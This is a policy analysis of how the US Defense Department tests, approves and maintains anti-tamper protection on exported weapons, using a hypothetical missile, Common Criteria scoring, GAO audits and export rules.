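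Programs must follow the Executive Agent's guidance on technical requirements, such as the AT Technical Implementation Guide. That guide is restricted, and the Executive Agent has since issued the DoD ATEA framework, so outsiders can't tell whether the four points still apply in their 2013 form.

The newer rules require special access programs to have an anti-tamper plan, even though these programs don't have to write an ordinary program protection plan. Programs must also keep monitoring the protection after delivery, including how new threats and major vulnerabilities affect it, so a clean report at Milestone C doesn't establish that the protection will hold for the life of the weapon.

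### Who runs the tests

The program office tests its own protection, according to AcqNotes' *Testing for Anti-Tamper*, a reference page updated in 2021. The program manager writes the test plan and pays for the work. The Executive Agent or the component's anti-tamper representative must approve the plan before Milestone C. The program office then tests actual or representative components while the Executive Agent watches. The results go to the milestone decision authority.

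A witness can catch testers skipping a step or interpreting a result too favorably, but sees only the planned tests. Those tests are mainly meant to confirm that the protection is in the system and works according to the anti-tamper plan. In the missile example, the Executive Agent's staff could watch every test and approve every result without ever looking at the port.

The program manager and the Executive Agent can also agree to send protected parts to the Executive Agent's laboratories for further analysis. Analysts there may be able to go beyond the scripted tests and look for ways to defeat the protection, which would give a better idea of how long it might last. This step is negotiable, and the manager has reasons to avoid it. It uses up time and hardware, and any weakness it finds will cost more to fix than it would have earlier.

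### Evaluation from outside the program

Directive 5200.47E addresses part of this problem by requiring each Department of Defense component to conduct "program-independent evaluations" of anti-tamper protection. The Executive Agent writes the guidelines and manages the resources for these evaluations, so a program manager should not be able to prevent one by refusing to pay.

An evaluator who is independent of the program can still belong to the same military service. An Air Force laboratory may evaluate an Air Force missile while the service's commanders hope to export it. This is better than having the missile's engineers judge their own work, but less independent than an evaluation by another service or an outside laboratory.

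Evaluators check compliance with the protection and performance requirements set by the program and the department. The directive defines testing and evaluation as determining "the degree to which" the protection meets those requirements, so evaluators can report more than pass or fail. But meeting the requirements does not guarantee adequate protection. If the program required its protection to last two years and the secret will be valuable for ten, protection that fully met the requirement would still leave the secret exposed for most of that time.

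The requirements may well include a minimum delay, since programs are supposed to record how long they expect their protection to last. But the directive does not mention one, and the technical guidance that might mention one is restricted.

### What an evaluator needs

An evaluator needs several samples, because a team with only two may never try the riskier methods that an attacker with a fleet would use. Some samples should come from the production line, because a coating that a specialist applied by hand to a prototype may be thicker or more even than the factory's.

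Evaluators also need the circuit drawings, the source code and an honest list of the weaknesses that worried the designers. A foreign laboratory would not start with these documents, but it may have years to work out the design, or may get it from a spy. Evaluators have months, and knowing the design helps them concentrate on the weakest points. They can then estimate how much longer an outsider would have taken.

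Time is the hardest thing to provide. Suppose a program thinks its protection will last an average of either 5 or 10 years, with equal probability. For simplicity, also suppose an attacker's chance of success stays the same from month to month. A team tries to break the protection for a year and fails.

The weaker version would survive such a year about 82 percent of the time, and the stronger version about 90 percent. The failed attack raises the program's confidence in the stronger version from 50 percent to only about 52 or 53 percent. In the earlier comparison of two protection packages, the program had to be 67 percent confident before the more expensive one was worth buying. By this calculation, the evaluators would have to keep failing for about seven years for the program's confidence to reach that level.

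If design knowledge let the evaluators work seven times as fast as an outsider, they could do an outsider's seven years of work in one year. That ratio is an illustration. The real ratio would vary between protections, and might be highest where the protection depends mostly on hiding how it works.

A successful attack is much more informative than a failed one. If the team gets the algorithm in three months, the program knows, without assuming anything about average delays, that people with that much skill and information can defeat the protection that quickly.

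Finally, evaluators need to be able to report failure to someone who can act on it. The Executive Agent must confirm that a system meets its anti-tamper requirements before export, so a report of failure that reaches that office could hold up a sale. The directive does not specify who receives the evaluators' report, whether the program can ask for changes to it, or what must happen after a failure. A program might fix the weakness, accept the risk or lower the requirement, and the record should show which it chose.

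### Civilian tests with public rules

Civilian security testing also treats whether a protection is present and how strong it is as separate questions. The results for a particular weapon are secret, but the rules for civilian tests are public and show how strength might be measured.

Testing under FIPS 140-3 mainly checks for required features. The maker chooses one of the standard's four levels and sends the product to an accredited laboratory, which checks it against a published list of requirements. A joint program of the U.S. and Canadian governments reviews the laboratory's report before issuing a certificate. A buyer can be fairly confident that a certified device has the sensors or coating its level requires, but the certificate includes no estimate of how many months a well-funded team would need to break into the device.

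Under Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products, the maker states what the product protects and against what kind of attacker. Laboratory staff then look for vulnerabilities and try to exploit them. At the higher levels, the maker must also give the staff design information, and the staff must consider more capable attackers.

The evaluators rate each attack by its "attack potential", a score for the effort needed to find and carry it out. They add up points for five factors. The table gives the values from the 2017 edition of the evaluation manual. A revised edition came out in 2022, and anyone scoring a real product should use the tables in force for that evaluation.

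| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time | Up to 1 day: 0; 1 week: 1; 2 weeks: 2; 1 month: 4; 2 months: 7; 3 months: 10; 4 months: 13; 5 months: 15; 6 months: 17; longer: 19 |
| Expertise | Layman: 0; proficient: 3; expert: 6; experts in several fields: 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0; restricted: 3; sensitive: 7; critical: 11 |
| Access to the product | Unlimited: 0; easy: 1; moderate: 4; difficult: 10 |
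| Equipment | Standard: 0; specialized: 4; custom-made: 7; several kinds of custom-made equipment: 9 |

A company shares "restricted" knowledge with partners under a confidentiality agreement, keeps "sensitive" knowledge within particular teams, and limits "critical" knowledge to a few people. The score for access depends on how long the attacker needs the product and how many samples the attack requires. That score is zero if samples are freely available and there is no risk of anyone noticing.

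The total determines what kind of attacker could succeed:

| Score of the attack | Attack potential needed | The product resists attackers with |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | No rating |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-basic | Basic potential |
| 14–19 | Moderate | Enhanced-basic potential |
| 20–24 | High | Moderate potential |
| 25 or more | Beyond high | High potential |

A product's rating depends on the lowest-scoring attack that works, for the same reason that a missile's delay depends on its quickest attack path.

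### Scoring the missile's processor

An attacker has two paths to the processor in the hypothetical missile. Getting through the enclosure, the coating and the key protection takes 27 months and is assumed to require experts in several fields and custom-made equipment. Going through the port takes 4 months and is assumed to require one kind of expert with specialized equipment. The attacker owns a fleet of the missiles and needs no secret documents, so neither path earns points for access or knowledge.

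| Attack path | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Access | Equipment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the layers, 27 months | 19 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 34 |
| Through the port, 4 months | 13 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 23 |

The processor's score is 23, regardless of the 34 points for the other path, so it resists attackers with moderate potential but not those with high potential. A state laboratory would normally belong in the high group or above it.

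If engineers strengthen the port so that an attack through it takes 15 months, its time score rises from 13 to 19 and its total to 29, which gives the processor the top rating. But the algorithm has to stay secret for 10 years (120 months), and an adversary who gets a missile at delivery will have the algorithm after 15 months, leaving it exposed for the remaining 105.

This happens because the scale's top step covers every attack longer than six months, so one that takes seven months gets the same 19 points as one that takes ten years. That is reasonable for choosing between civilian products, which their owners can update or replace, but it is a serious limitation for an exported missile, whose owner may keep it for 25 years. A military version would need more steps above six months, or evaluators would have to report the estimated delay separately.

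The points for access can also mislead a weapons program that buys a civilian product. Suppose a security module scores 27 in a guarded data center, with 10 of those points for difficult access. On an adversary's lab bench, it would lose those 10 points and score 17, which means it would resist only attackers with enhanced-basic potential instead of those with high potential.

Secrecy affects the knowledge score. If the attack through the original port required sensitive design information, it would score 30 instead of 23. Those seven points would disappear if a spy obtained the information, or if the United States had to give it to the ally's repair crews. An attacker might also work out the design from the hardware, in which case the evaluators should count the extra time this takes instead of the knowledge points.

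For smart cards and similar chips, evaluators use a different table, which scores finding an attack separately from repeating it. The difficulty of repeating an attack matters a great deal to a bank, because a thief who needs months for each card will not steal much. For the missile, almost all that matters is how hard the attack is to find, because the attacker has to succeed only once.

The scores are also evaluators' judgments, based on the methods known today. A new technique or cheaper equipment can lower a product's score without any change to the product. Even so, evaluators must state their assumptions, and another laboratory can dispute a particular score. The public documents on anti-tamper protection describe no comparable method for weapons.

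### The missing measures of effectiveness

In 2008, GAO complained that program managers had no way to judge how much protection was enough. The department responded by improving its training for managers, and later it began building anti-tamper features into weapons earlier in their design. GAO's *Critical Technologies* (2015) described these as positive steps but noted that neither GAO nor the department had evaluated their impact, so the department could not show that its weapons had become harder to reverse-engineer.

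Five years later, GAO's *Ensuring the Effective Protection of Technologies Critical to U.S. National Security Interests*, a web page archived in December 2020, still called on the anti-tamper program to develop measures of its performance. It also called on the department to coordinate its anti-tamper efforts better.

GAO's broader audit, *DOD Critical Technologies* (January 2021), examined a task force that was reorganizing how the department identified and protected important technology. Its findings are relevant to anti-tamper protection because it included the anti-tamper policy among the programs that protect such technology. They are not specific to anti-tamper, however, since the audit covered every kind of protection and the task force's first mandatory measures dealt with sensitive unclassified information.

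The task force had not chosen metrics to assess whether programs were carrying out their assigned protections or whether those protections were sufficient. One official said the task force might let program offices decide how to assess their own protections. The task force had no plans for a department-wide measure of sufficiency.

GAO recommended that the department develop metrics for both and review them periodically. The department partly agreed. HSToday reported that it recognized a need for ways to assess effectiveness and said the deputy secretary was considering future responsibilities for technology protection, which might include metrics "or other mechanisms."

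In July 2021 the department moved the task force's work to several offices, including that of the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who is also responsible for the anti-tamper directive. According to the web page for GAO's *DOD Critical Technologies*, the department later took steps to share information about problems, make protections more consistent and assign responsibility for them. But as of November 2024 it was still working out how to develop the metrics.

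The department could fairly easily measure whether programs carry out protections, by counting how many have an approved anti-tamper plan or how many had an independent evaluation before their first export. Measuring whether the protections are sufficient is harder, because someone has to estimate how long they would delay an adversary.

One possible measure is the estimated delay divided by how long the secret needs protection. The missile's original design delays an attacker for 4 of the 120 months, or about 3 percent. Fixing the port raises that to 27 months, or about 23 percent. These estimates would have wide margins of error, but a program that scored 3 percent would clearly need attention before one that scored 90 percent. The department could compare its programs this way in secret. It may already do something similar, but it had not shown GAO a department-wide system for it.

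### Why silence is weak evidence

A lack of reports that anyone has defeated a weapon's protection is weak evidence that the protection works, because a successful attack may never come to light. A bank notices when thieves break into its equipment and take money, but a foreign laboratory that extracts an algorithm leaves the original in place, and its government has every reason to keep quiet.

Suppose officials think there is a 30 percent chance that an adversary has already extracted the missile's algorithm, but they have heard nothing about it. If they would have had an 80 percent chance of hearing about an extraction, the silence should reduce their estimate to about 8 percent. If they would have had only a 10 percent chance, it should reduce the estimate only to about 28 percent.

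The public knows even less than officials do about whether the protection holds, because a breach becomes public only if the United States discovers it and someone discloses it. The government would often have good reasons to keep it secret. The first visible sign might be missiles missing their targets in a war, and even then commanders might blame a new jammer without knowing that its designers had studied one of those missiles.

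The absence of known breaches can also mean that nobody has tried. If no capable adversary has obtained a missile, officials can learn little from that absence about how well its coating works. The absence is somewhat more informative once missiles have been lost or exported, because more adversaries have had an opportunity, but the chance that one of them has succeeded is also higher.

### What secrecy does to testing

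Secrecy can add protection. The Common Criteria score for an attack's difficulty rises by 11 points if the attack requires critical design knowledge, one more than if it takes three months instead of a day. Publishing evaluation results could remove that protection, and a detailed report of a failed test would show an adversary where the weak point is.

But secrecy also limits the number of people who can find mistakes. Horgan's *Protect your Program's Secrets* announces a Defense Department website that brings together anti-tamper policies, assessments and training. Users need a government access card, so academic researchers and most foreign customers can't use the site to check the department's work. The customers have their own reason to want to know whether the protection works, since an enemy that learns to jam the missile can also jam the ones they bought.

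Outside researchers do test civilian products this way, and recent published research suggests that much commercial protected hardware is considerably weaker against an attacker with physical access than against a remote one. Researchers can buy these products and publish what they find, so a company can't easily keep its other customers from learning about a flaw. When evaluators find a flaw in a classified product, whether people in other programs learn of it depends on the department's channels and on who has the right clearance.

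The department could reduce this disadvantage without publishing its designs. It could have another service's laboratory repeat some evaluations, or give cleared outside specialists a few missiles and a year to work on them. It could also publish totals, such as the number of systems that failed their first independent evaluation. That number would show whether the evaluators were finding problems, and it would not help anyone open a particular missile.

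## Approving the export and maintaining protection for decades

Before a weapon with critical technology can be exported, the Executive Agent must approve its anti-tamper plan and accept its test results. The protection then has to keep working for as long as the secret is worth protecting, while the weapon belongs to a buyer who mainly wants it ready for use.

### From the request to the shipment

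DSCA's *Technology Transfer and Disclosure*, a chapter of the agency's Security Assistance Management Manual, contains the rules for government-to-government sales. Suppose an ally sends a letter of request for 1,000 of the invented missiles. The implementing agency, the military service or defense agency handling the sale, checks with the Executive Agent that the missile has an approved anti-tamper plan. An established missile should already have one, because the Executive Agent normally approves the final plan before the critical design review. If it doesn't, the program office has to submit a plan at least 60 days before it intends to make the offer.

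The United States can't make the offer until the Executive Agent approves the plan in writing. The contract also has to include whatever the protection will need during its service life, along with the cost. The implementing agency then certifies to DSCA that the sale complies with the anti-tamper requirements.

Testing has to be complete 60 days before the hardware leaves the country, and the missiles can't ship until the Executive Agent confirms in writing that the results are satisfactory.

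These rules are much firmer than those in DSCA's *Anti-Tamper Policy Compliance* (2005), which required the implementing agency to coordinate with the Executive Agent before proposing a sale and then to certify its own compliance. The 2005 rules set no deadlines and did not mention written approval of a plan or testing before export.

The current rules allow the United States to sign a contract before it knows whether the anti-tamper protection works. If a missile fails its tests a year later, the ally may already have paid for part of the order and built storage for it. The Executive Agent can hold up the shipment but will be under strong pressure to accept a weak result. A program can avoid this by finishing the tests before it makes the offer, which is realistic for a missile already in production but harder for a new one.

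For sensitive weapons, officials can start some reviews before the formal request. The U.S. military group in the buyer's country assesses whether the country can safeguard the weapon and whether it trades arms with potential American adversaries. Officials also report whether the country expects to do major repairs in its own depots. The anti-tamper engineers need to know this early, because an enclosure can tolerate much less error if only American technicians will open it than if a foreign depot has to open it regularly.

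### Conditions on commercial sales

*Transfer of Defense Articles* (Arabia, Lucas and Vassalotti, 2023) reports that the State Department issued licenses for commercial sales worth $153.7 billion in fiscal 2022, while foreign customers used their own money to buy $43.1 billion of arms through government sales. Companies don't deliver everything their licenses allow, so these figures exaggerate the difference. Even so, anti-tamper rules that covered only government sales would miss a large share of exports.

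In a commercial sale, the license does part of what the contract would otherwise do. The State Department can make approval conditional on protecting particular technology, and the Executive Agent still has to confirm that the system meets its anti-tamper requirements. For some major weapons that American companies produce with foreign partners, the regulations are meant to allow exports without the usual licensing process. This saves a great deal of paperwork but leaves fewer chances to notice that a protection has become outdated.

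### What the buyer learns and promises

A buyer learns almost nothing about the protection from the contract, not even whether its own missiles have any. The note that the U.S. government "may incorporate" such protection is now part of DSCA's *Letter of Offer and Acceptance (LOA) Standard Terms and Conditions*, so even a contract for training contains it. Before DSCA's *Update of Letter of Offer and Acceptance (LOA) Standard Terms and Conditions* (2010), only contracts that included equipment had the note.

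The United States promises that anti-tamper protection will not interfere with maintenance. That promise does not cover a case in which a mechanic ignores the technical documentation and opens the wrong cover, and the missile erases its key.

The buyer may have to bear the loss even if the mechanic did nothing wrong. The United States gives no general warranty, and it normally rejects claims that arrive more than a year after delivery. It can make an exception for hidden defects in unusual and compelling circumstances. In the earlier example of false alarms, the ally loses about one missile a year for 25 years, so only about one of those losses would fall within the normal claim period. The buyer can ask for a contractor's warranty but has to pay extra for it.

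In return for the weapons, the buyer promises to:

- use them only for agreed purposes, such as self-defense
- get U.S. consent before transferring, modifying or copying them
- protect them to substantially the same degree as the United States does
- let U.S. officials inspect them and the records that account for them

Most of these promises come from the Arms Export Control Act, which covers both government and commercial sales. DSCU's *Technology Transfer, Disclosure, Export Controls, and International Programs Security* groups the act's security conditions under transfer, use and protection.

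The standard terms do not mention reverse engineering. Building a copy of a missile would clearly break the contract, and the United States could argue that taking one apart to study it is not an agreed use. But a buyer that only studied the missile and did not share what it learned could more plausibly argue that it had complied.

The standard terms explicitly require a buyer to report a compromise only when the item is classified and the two governments have no separate security agreement. Critical technology can be unclassified, so a buyer might lose an important component without an explicit duty under these terms to report it. Terms written for a particular weapon can add that duty.

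The governments have to settle any disagreement about this through consultations, because the contract rules out international tribunals and other third parties. The United States can threaten to withhold future sales, but it may be reluctant to threaten an ally it depends on. Contract terms are therefore useful, but they can't adequately replace anti-tamper protection.

### Designing a weapon for export

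Defense exportability features are early design changes that allow a version of a system to be exported safely. They can include anti-tamper protection and ways to remove or limit capabilities that foreign buyers should not have.

For example, the missile's designers could put its jamming algorithm in a replaceable processor module. American missiles would have the best algorithm, and exported ones would have a simpler algorithm that is no longer secret. An enemy who opened an exported missile would learn nothing about the better algorithm. However, the ally would get a less capable missile, and engineers would have to test and support two versions for decades.

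Exportability features are hard to fund at the right time. Under the standard terms, a foreign buyer pays whatever its order costs the U.S. government, even if that exceeds the estimate. This works for changes that engineers make after the buyer has signed. But adding the features is cheapest years earlier, when there may be no buyer. The American weapons program then has to pay for features to support sales that might never happen, out of a budget that usually has no separate money for anti-tamper protection. In its 2004 review, GAO found one program for which Congress had authorized such money.

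Sharing the cost of protection makes early work more attractive. If U.S. forces bought another 1,000 of the hypothetical missiles with the same protection as the ally's, the cost of protection would fall from about $28,400 per missile to about $15,900. This would be a saving only if the American missiles needed the protection anyway.

*Reforming Foreign Defense Sales to Improve Speed and Accountability*, President Trump's executive order of April 9, 2025, made early exportability a presidential priority. It defines exportability as building technology protection into a system early in acquisition so that the United States can export it. The order gave the Secretaries of State and Defense 90 days to submit a plan for requiring exportability in the early stages of acquisition.

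The order provides no money for this and depends on funds that Congress appropriates. A program manager choosing between an exportability feature and a test of the missile's engine therefore has much the same incentives as before, unless the department sets money aside or refuses to approve designs that lack the feature.

### The push for faster sales

Besides addressing exportability, the 2025 order called for agencies to make decisions in parallel and to consolidate their approvals for releasing technology and classified information. The president also asked for a review of which weapons can be bought only through the U.S. government, so that this restriction would cover just the most sensitive technology.

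Ten months later, on February 6, 2026, the president issued *Establishing an America First Arms Transfer Strategy*. The order treats arms sales as a way to pay for American factories as well as to arm allies. It called for a catalog of weapons that the United States would encourage allies to buy, and for a plan to simplify the "onerous" process of getting permission to transfer American weapons from one foreign owner to another. It also created a task force to oversee the strategy. The military services' acquisition chiefs were to report to the task force on making priority systems exportable, which suggests that the 2025 goal had not been fully met.

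The order gave the Pentagon 90 days to develop clear criteria for deciding which weapons need enhanced end-use monitoring. DSCA issued them on May 13, six days after the deadline, in its *Enhanced End Use Monitoring Criteria SAMM Chapter 8 Update* (2026).

DSCA's manual also now has some reviews running in parallel. When a sale includes technology covered by the Missile Technology Control Regime, an international arrangement to limit the spread of missiles, the implementing agency develops the contract while a nonproliferation group reviews the sale. The agency is to assume the group will approve unless the State Department says otherwise, but the United States cannot make an offer until the group has approved the sale.

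The manual's anti-tamper requirements were still in place in late November 2026. The implementing agency needed the Executive Agent's written approval before offering a weapon and again before shipping it.

There is a good case for faster sales. An ally waiting years for a missile is less able to defend itself and may buy from another country. The United States would then lose the larger production run and the chance to fight alongside an ally with the same equipment. Doing reviews in parallel can save time without making any of them less thorough. Three independent reviews of 45, 60 and 90 days would take 195 days one after another, but only 90 days in parallel.

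Less time is saved if one review depends on another. Anti-tamper reviewers have to know which version of the missile the ally will get. If officials decide on day 80 to remove a capability, the reviewers may have to start again. Proceeding as if the sale will be approved also makes a late objection more disruptive, because the contract may be nearly finished and the ally may already expect the sale. Elsewhere, the manual warns officials not to give foreign governments a false impression that the United States is ready to release classified technology.

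More sales would also increase the risk of exposure, even if every review were as careful as before, because each new owner adds bases, repair shops and people who could lose a missile or sell its secrets. Easier transfers between foreign owners would have the same effect, although the president told officials to consider the security risks when simplifying the process.

Designing weapons for export early is the safest way to speed up sales, because it improves their protection instead of giving reviewers less time to examine poorly protected weapons. It is also the slowest to show results, because most weapons that allies can buy in 2026 use designs finished years ago.

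### Inspections after delivery

The Pentagon monitors weapons from government sales through its Golden Sentry program, and the State Department monitors commercial sales through Blue Lantern. DSCA's *End Use Monitoring (EUM)* describes Golden Sentry as covering a weapon from the transfer of title until its disposal. Title normally passes at the manufacturer's loading facility, so monitoring can begin before the weapon leaves the United States.

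Most weapons get routine monitoring. Enhanced monitoring adds an annual inventory by serial number and inspections of the buyer's storage sites. Under the May 2026 criteria, a service that recommends enhanced monitoring must consider whether an unauthorized transfer would expose critical program information or embedded encryption, and whether terrorists or saboteurs could easily carry and hide the weapon. A general, an admiral or a senior civilian official must sign the recommendation, and DSCA and the State Department decide whether to accept it.

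Having critical program information does not automatically put a weapon under enhanced monitoring, and the services must reconsider every year whether each monitored weapon still needs it. Relaxing monitoring makes sense when a technology has lost its value, since inspections take up American and foreign staff time. It could be a mistake if officials do so because they trust an anti-tamper design that has become outdated.

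A storage site needs certification before it can receive weapons under enhanced monitoring. The services send DSCA the serial numbers before shipment, and American staff in the buyer's country use them to check the inventory. The staff also check that the buyer reports missiles it has fired in tests, training or combat, because a missing missile could otherwise be mistaken for one that had been fired. DSCA supplies cable and label seals, which the staff must keep under control.

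Some inspections have covered anti-tamper protection directly. DSCA's *Security Assistance Management Manual (SAMM), E-Change 186* contains contract language from 2011 for buyers of JASSM, an air-launched cruise missile. Under it, the buyer agrees to checks of serial numbers, storage, "anti-tampering measures" and its plans for sending missiles away for repair.

The public can no longer compare that language with the current version. In April 2025, DSCA's *Establishment of the Common Access Card-Enabled SAMM Site* (2025) moved the terms for JASSM and many other weapons, along with the list of weapons under enhanced monitoring, to a website for users with a government access card.

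Annual inspections work best alongside strong anti-tamper protection. Suppose inspections are exactly a year apart, and a corrupt officer secretly gives one of the missiles to a foreign laboratory at a random time between them. If the laboratory can extract the algorithm through the maintenance port in 4 months, it has a two-thirds chance of finishing before an inspector notices that the missile is gone. If it needs 27 months, inspectors will visit at least twice before it finishes.

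Noticing the loss of a missile gives the United States time to prepare a new algorithm. But the ally's government could hide the loss by falsely reporting that it fired the missile in training.

War makes inspections harder and battlefield losses more likely. DSCA has separate procedures for what it calls hostile environments, where the military services do not have to certify storage sites in the usual way. Inspectors can't safely visit a front line every year, so a weapon likely to see combat has to depend more on its built-in protection.

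### When Americans guard the weapon

When the engineering isn't ready, the United States sometimes uses people to protect a weapon, which is called procedural protection. One program in GAO's 2004 report was still waiting for a way to protect miniaturized components, so U.S. military personnel guarded the system in a locked room when it was abroad.

Defense officials told GAO that physical security can be less reliable than anti-tamper protection. A guard can make a mistake, and a locked room offers no protection once the system leaves it. Physical security was still a reasonable temporary solution because American personnel kept control of the system. Without the guards, the program might have had to keep the system in the United States or use it abroad unprotected until the anti-tamper technique was ready.

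The United States can also require guards for weapons it has sold. DSCA's 2026 rules allow extra measures for selected weapons, such as keeping them in U.S. custody, monitoring them electronically or testing them frequently. The buyer must pay for these measures with its own money or with American military aid.

Guarding is expensive because a post must be staffed around the clock, which takes 168 hours a week, or a little over four people working 40 hours each. With leave and training, five is more realistic. If each costs $200,000 a year, a made-up figure, the post costs $1 million a year. Over the missile's 25 years in service, the total is $25 million, the same as the cost of developing its anti-tamper protection. An ally that keeps its missiles at five bases would pay five times as much, and the guards still could not protect a missile after an aircraft took off with it.

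### Repairs, keys and updates

The people who repair an exported weapon may have more access to its secrets than anyone else in the buyer's country. Under the standard terms, a foreign contractor that handles a classified item needs security clearances from the buyer's government for its facility and for every employee with access. If that government's checks are poor, it may clear a technician who works for a foreign intelligence service.

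The United States can limit what repair crews learn. It sells detailed drawings and specifications only if there is no other workable way to maintain the equipment, and it can reserve the most sensitive repairs for American depots. The services have to tell DSCA when a weapon under enhanced monitoring arrives at or returns from a repair facility, so that a missile away for repair does not drop out of the inventory.

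Encryption equipment has to be accounted for separately. NATO members, Australia and New Zealand check controlled communications equipment under their own rules. In other countries that have signed a suitable security agreement, American custodians funded by the sales program do the checks. In countries without an agreement, the U.S. office that manages security cooperation there does them. A program could use similar arrangements for the codes that open a missile's enclosure, but the arrangements would have to last as long as the missile.

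Updates are the best opportunity to improve old protection, because people who are allowed to change the missile already have it. But updating a whole fleet is slow. If a depot can update five missiles a week, a fleet of 1,000 takes almost four years, and during that time an opponent can look for a missile that still has the old protection. If the update also contains a better algorithm, the program should install the new protection first. Otherwise, the first updated missiles will have the better algorithm but only the old protection, which will make them the most valuable ones to steal.

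### Reports of tampering

American officials who suspect that a buyer has misused, transferred or altered a weapon must report it through the State Department. They also inform DSCA, the regional military command and the service that supplied the weapon. DSCA can send a team to investigate.

Evidence of tampering is often ambiguous. A depot might receive a missile with an erased key and a scratched cover. Someone may have tried to open it, or a crew may have dropped it and then tried to hide the damage. A log of sensor readings would help inspectors tell which happened, if the missile's designers included one and the log survived the erasure. Inspectors could also check whether other missiles from the same base had similar damage.

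A buyer may choose not to report a problem because doing so could lead to an investigation, embarrassment or a delay in the next delivery. The United States might learn more if buyers could report an honest mistake without fearing for their next order, although it would still need to investigate repeated mistakes.

A confirmed compromise should also start an engineering review. Woods told industry in 2022 that programs should determine whether they "can or need to" change their protection after such an event. With exports, a program may know exactly what is wrong with a missile's protection but have no practical way to fix the thousands of copies in foreign storage.

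### Why protection gets weaker

Some protection wears out as seals crack, sensors drift and batteries run down. If each of the ally's 1,000 missiles needs a new battery at years 5, 10, 15 and 20, the ally has to make 4,000 replacements. If one replacement in 1,000 accidentally cuts the power to the key, the ally loses about four missiles to routine maintenance. Manufacturers also stop making old chips, so a depot may have to fit a replacement that testers have never evaluated in that missile.

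A missile's encryption can weaken suddenly, even if the missile itself does not change. HAWK, a digital signature scheme, was a candidate for a U.S. standard for signatures that quantum computers could not forge, and it had survived two years of expert review. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes how Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, then found an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs.

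Halving a key's strength in bits cuts the time needed to break it by far more than half. A 128-bit key that loses half its strength is only as hard to find as a 64-bit key. Estimates from 1997 put the time needed to try every key at 10¹⁹ years for a 128-bit key and one year for a 64-bit key.

Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the attack did no direct damage. But if the missile had used a similar signature scheme to check its software, and a later discovery had made forgery practical, an attacker could have signed altered software that the missile would accept as genuine. This alone would not have revealed the jamming algorithm, which would still have been encrypted.

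A program can prepare for such discoveries by making the signature scheme replaceable. This is difficult if the first check is in permanent memory, which engineers chose because nobody can alter it. If they make that check updatable, they have to protect the update process from attackers. For a missile with 25 years of service left, the ability to replace a broken scheme is probably worth the extra risk, especially if the scheme has had only a few years of public scrutiny.

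Attackers also get better tools. AI models that can read and explain large programs are useful for reverse engineering, because much of the work is figuring out what unfamiliar code does. Obfuscation is especially vulnerable because it protects software mainly by making it tedious to understand. A tool that made an analyst ten times faster would cut a six-month study of the missile's software to about 18 days. AI helps less with slow physical work such as removing a coating, though it can help plan that work and interpret the measurements.

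The passage of time also helps the defender, because the secret has fewer years left to protect. The table shows both effects for a missile whose protection would delay an attacker by 120 months at delivery and whose algorithm stays valuable for 10 years. The last two columns show how long the protection would delay an attack begun in each year if better tools halved the delay every five years or every three years.

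| Year the adversary gets a missile | Delay needed (months) | Delay if it halves every 5 years (months) | Delay if it halves every 3 years (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 3 | 84 | 79 | 60 |
| 6 | 48 | 52 | 30 |
| 9 | 12 | 34 | 15 |

With the slower improvement, the protection falls short by about five months in year 3 and is more than adequate by year 6. With the faster improvement, it falls short by 24 months in year 3 and 18 months in year 6. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they ignore any better tools the attacker acquires during the attack. For the same reason, even an attack that began at delivery would take less than 120 months.

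The rates are invented, and real progress is less regular. A protection might hold for eight years and then fail in a week because someone publishes a new technique. A program should therefore review its protection after major discoveries as well as on a fixed schedule. Ideally it would also have a replacement ready before it needs one, because designing, testing and installing a replacement may take several years.

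When a review finds that the protection is too weak, the program can update the software, replace a module or ask for more monitoring. It could also develop a new algorithm and accept that an adversary may learn the old one. Replacing a module needs the ally's cooperation, and the standard contract terms do not require the ally to return its missiles for better protection. The ally has a good reason to agree, since an enemy who learns to jam one missile can jam them all. But it may refuse to send hundreds of missiles away while it expects a war.

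## Known failures and captured or copied weapons

Anti-tamper work can fail in three ways: the protection can break the weapon, the program can omit the protection, or an adversary can obtain the technology and exploit it. Engineers usually notice when a missile stops working, and an auditor can discover missing protection by asking the right manager. A foreign laboratory's success may stay secret for decades, so public evidence of compromised technology is much weaker than evidence of the other two failures.

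### Protection that broke the weapon

In its 2004 report, GAO described two programs whose protective coatings made their systems malfunction. One program needed a waiver to run a development test without the coating. The results therefore applied only to an uncoated weapon, and the program probably had to repeat some of the testing later.

The other program wanted to copy the techniques of a similar program but couldn't. It tried a generic coating instead, and the system malfunctioned. The program office then asked a national laboratory for help, but the laboratory's solution melted key components. Finally, the contractor developed a new coating and other protections for that system and applied them successfully.

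GAO did not report what the failed attempts cost or how long they took. It also did not assess how well the final protection would resist an attacker. "Successfully" probably means the weapon still worked with the protection in place.

Huber and Scott's advice to look for an existing technique first is still sensible. But a coating that works on one circuit board can ruin another, so a program that borrows a technique has to budget for testing it as if it were new. GAO recommended that the Executive Agent monitor whether developing generic techniques was worthwhile, and the department agreed after asking for more flexible wording.

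Both failures date from the first few years of the anti-tamper policy. Later programs may have learned from them, but there is little public evidence either way.

### Protection that never went in

When the policy was issued in 1999, one program had just received approval to start developing its system. Program officials thought it was already too late for anti-tamper protection, and the program received an interim waiver. It planned to add protection only if the system was approved for export. Representatives of the Executive Committee told GAO that the department could grant a waiver when a program had a compelling reason.

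The department's 2002 draft guidance asked for only a first concept by the start of development, so that stage was not late by its standards. The officials may have been right that their budget and schedule had no room for protection, but the design should still have been fairly easy to change.

Waiting for an export decision also ignores battlefield losses. Another program had already lost an estimated 30 unprotected systems that way.

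If an enemy extracts a secret from an unprotected weapon, the loss is a failure of management and does not show that coatings, sensors or encryption are ineffective. An analyst has to know whether a captured weapon had these protections before using it to judge how well they work.

### Technology that reached other countries

The United States has not disclosed whether any of the weapons in the table had anti-tamper protection, although the oldest were designed decades before the anti-tamper program existed.

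| Weapon | Best-supported facts | What is alleged or unclear | Age relative to the 1999 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM-9 Sidewinder missile | The Soviet Union built a copy | Whether its engineers worked mainly from a missile or from stolen plans | Older |
| TOW anti-tank missile | Iran built a copy | When the work began and how well the copy performs | Older |
| Harpoon antiship missile | The United States accused Pakistan of altering some, and Pakistan denied it | Whether Pakistan altered any | The suspected missiles are older |
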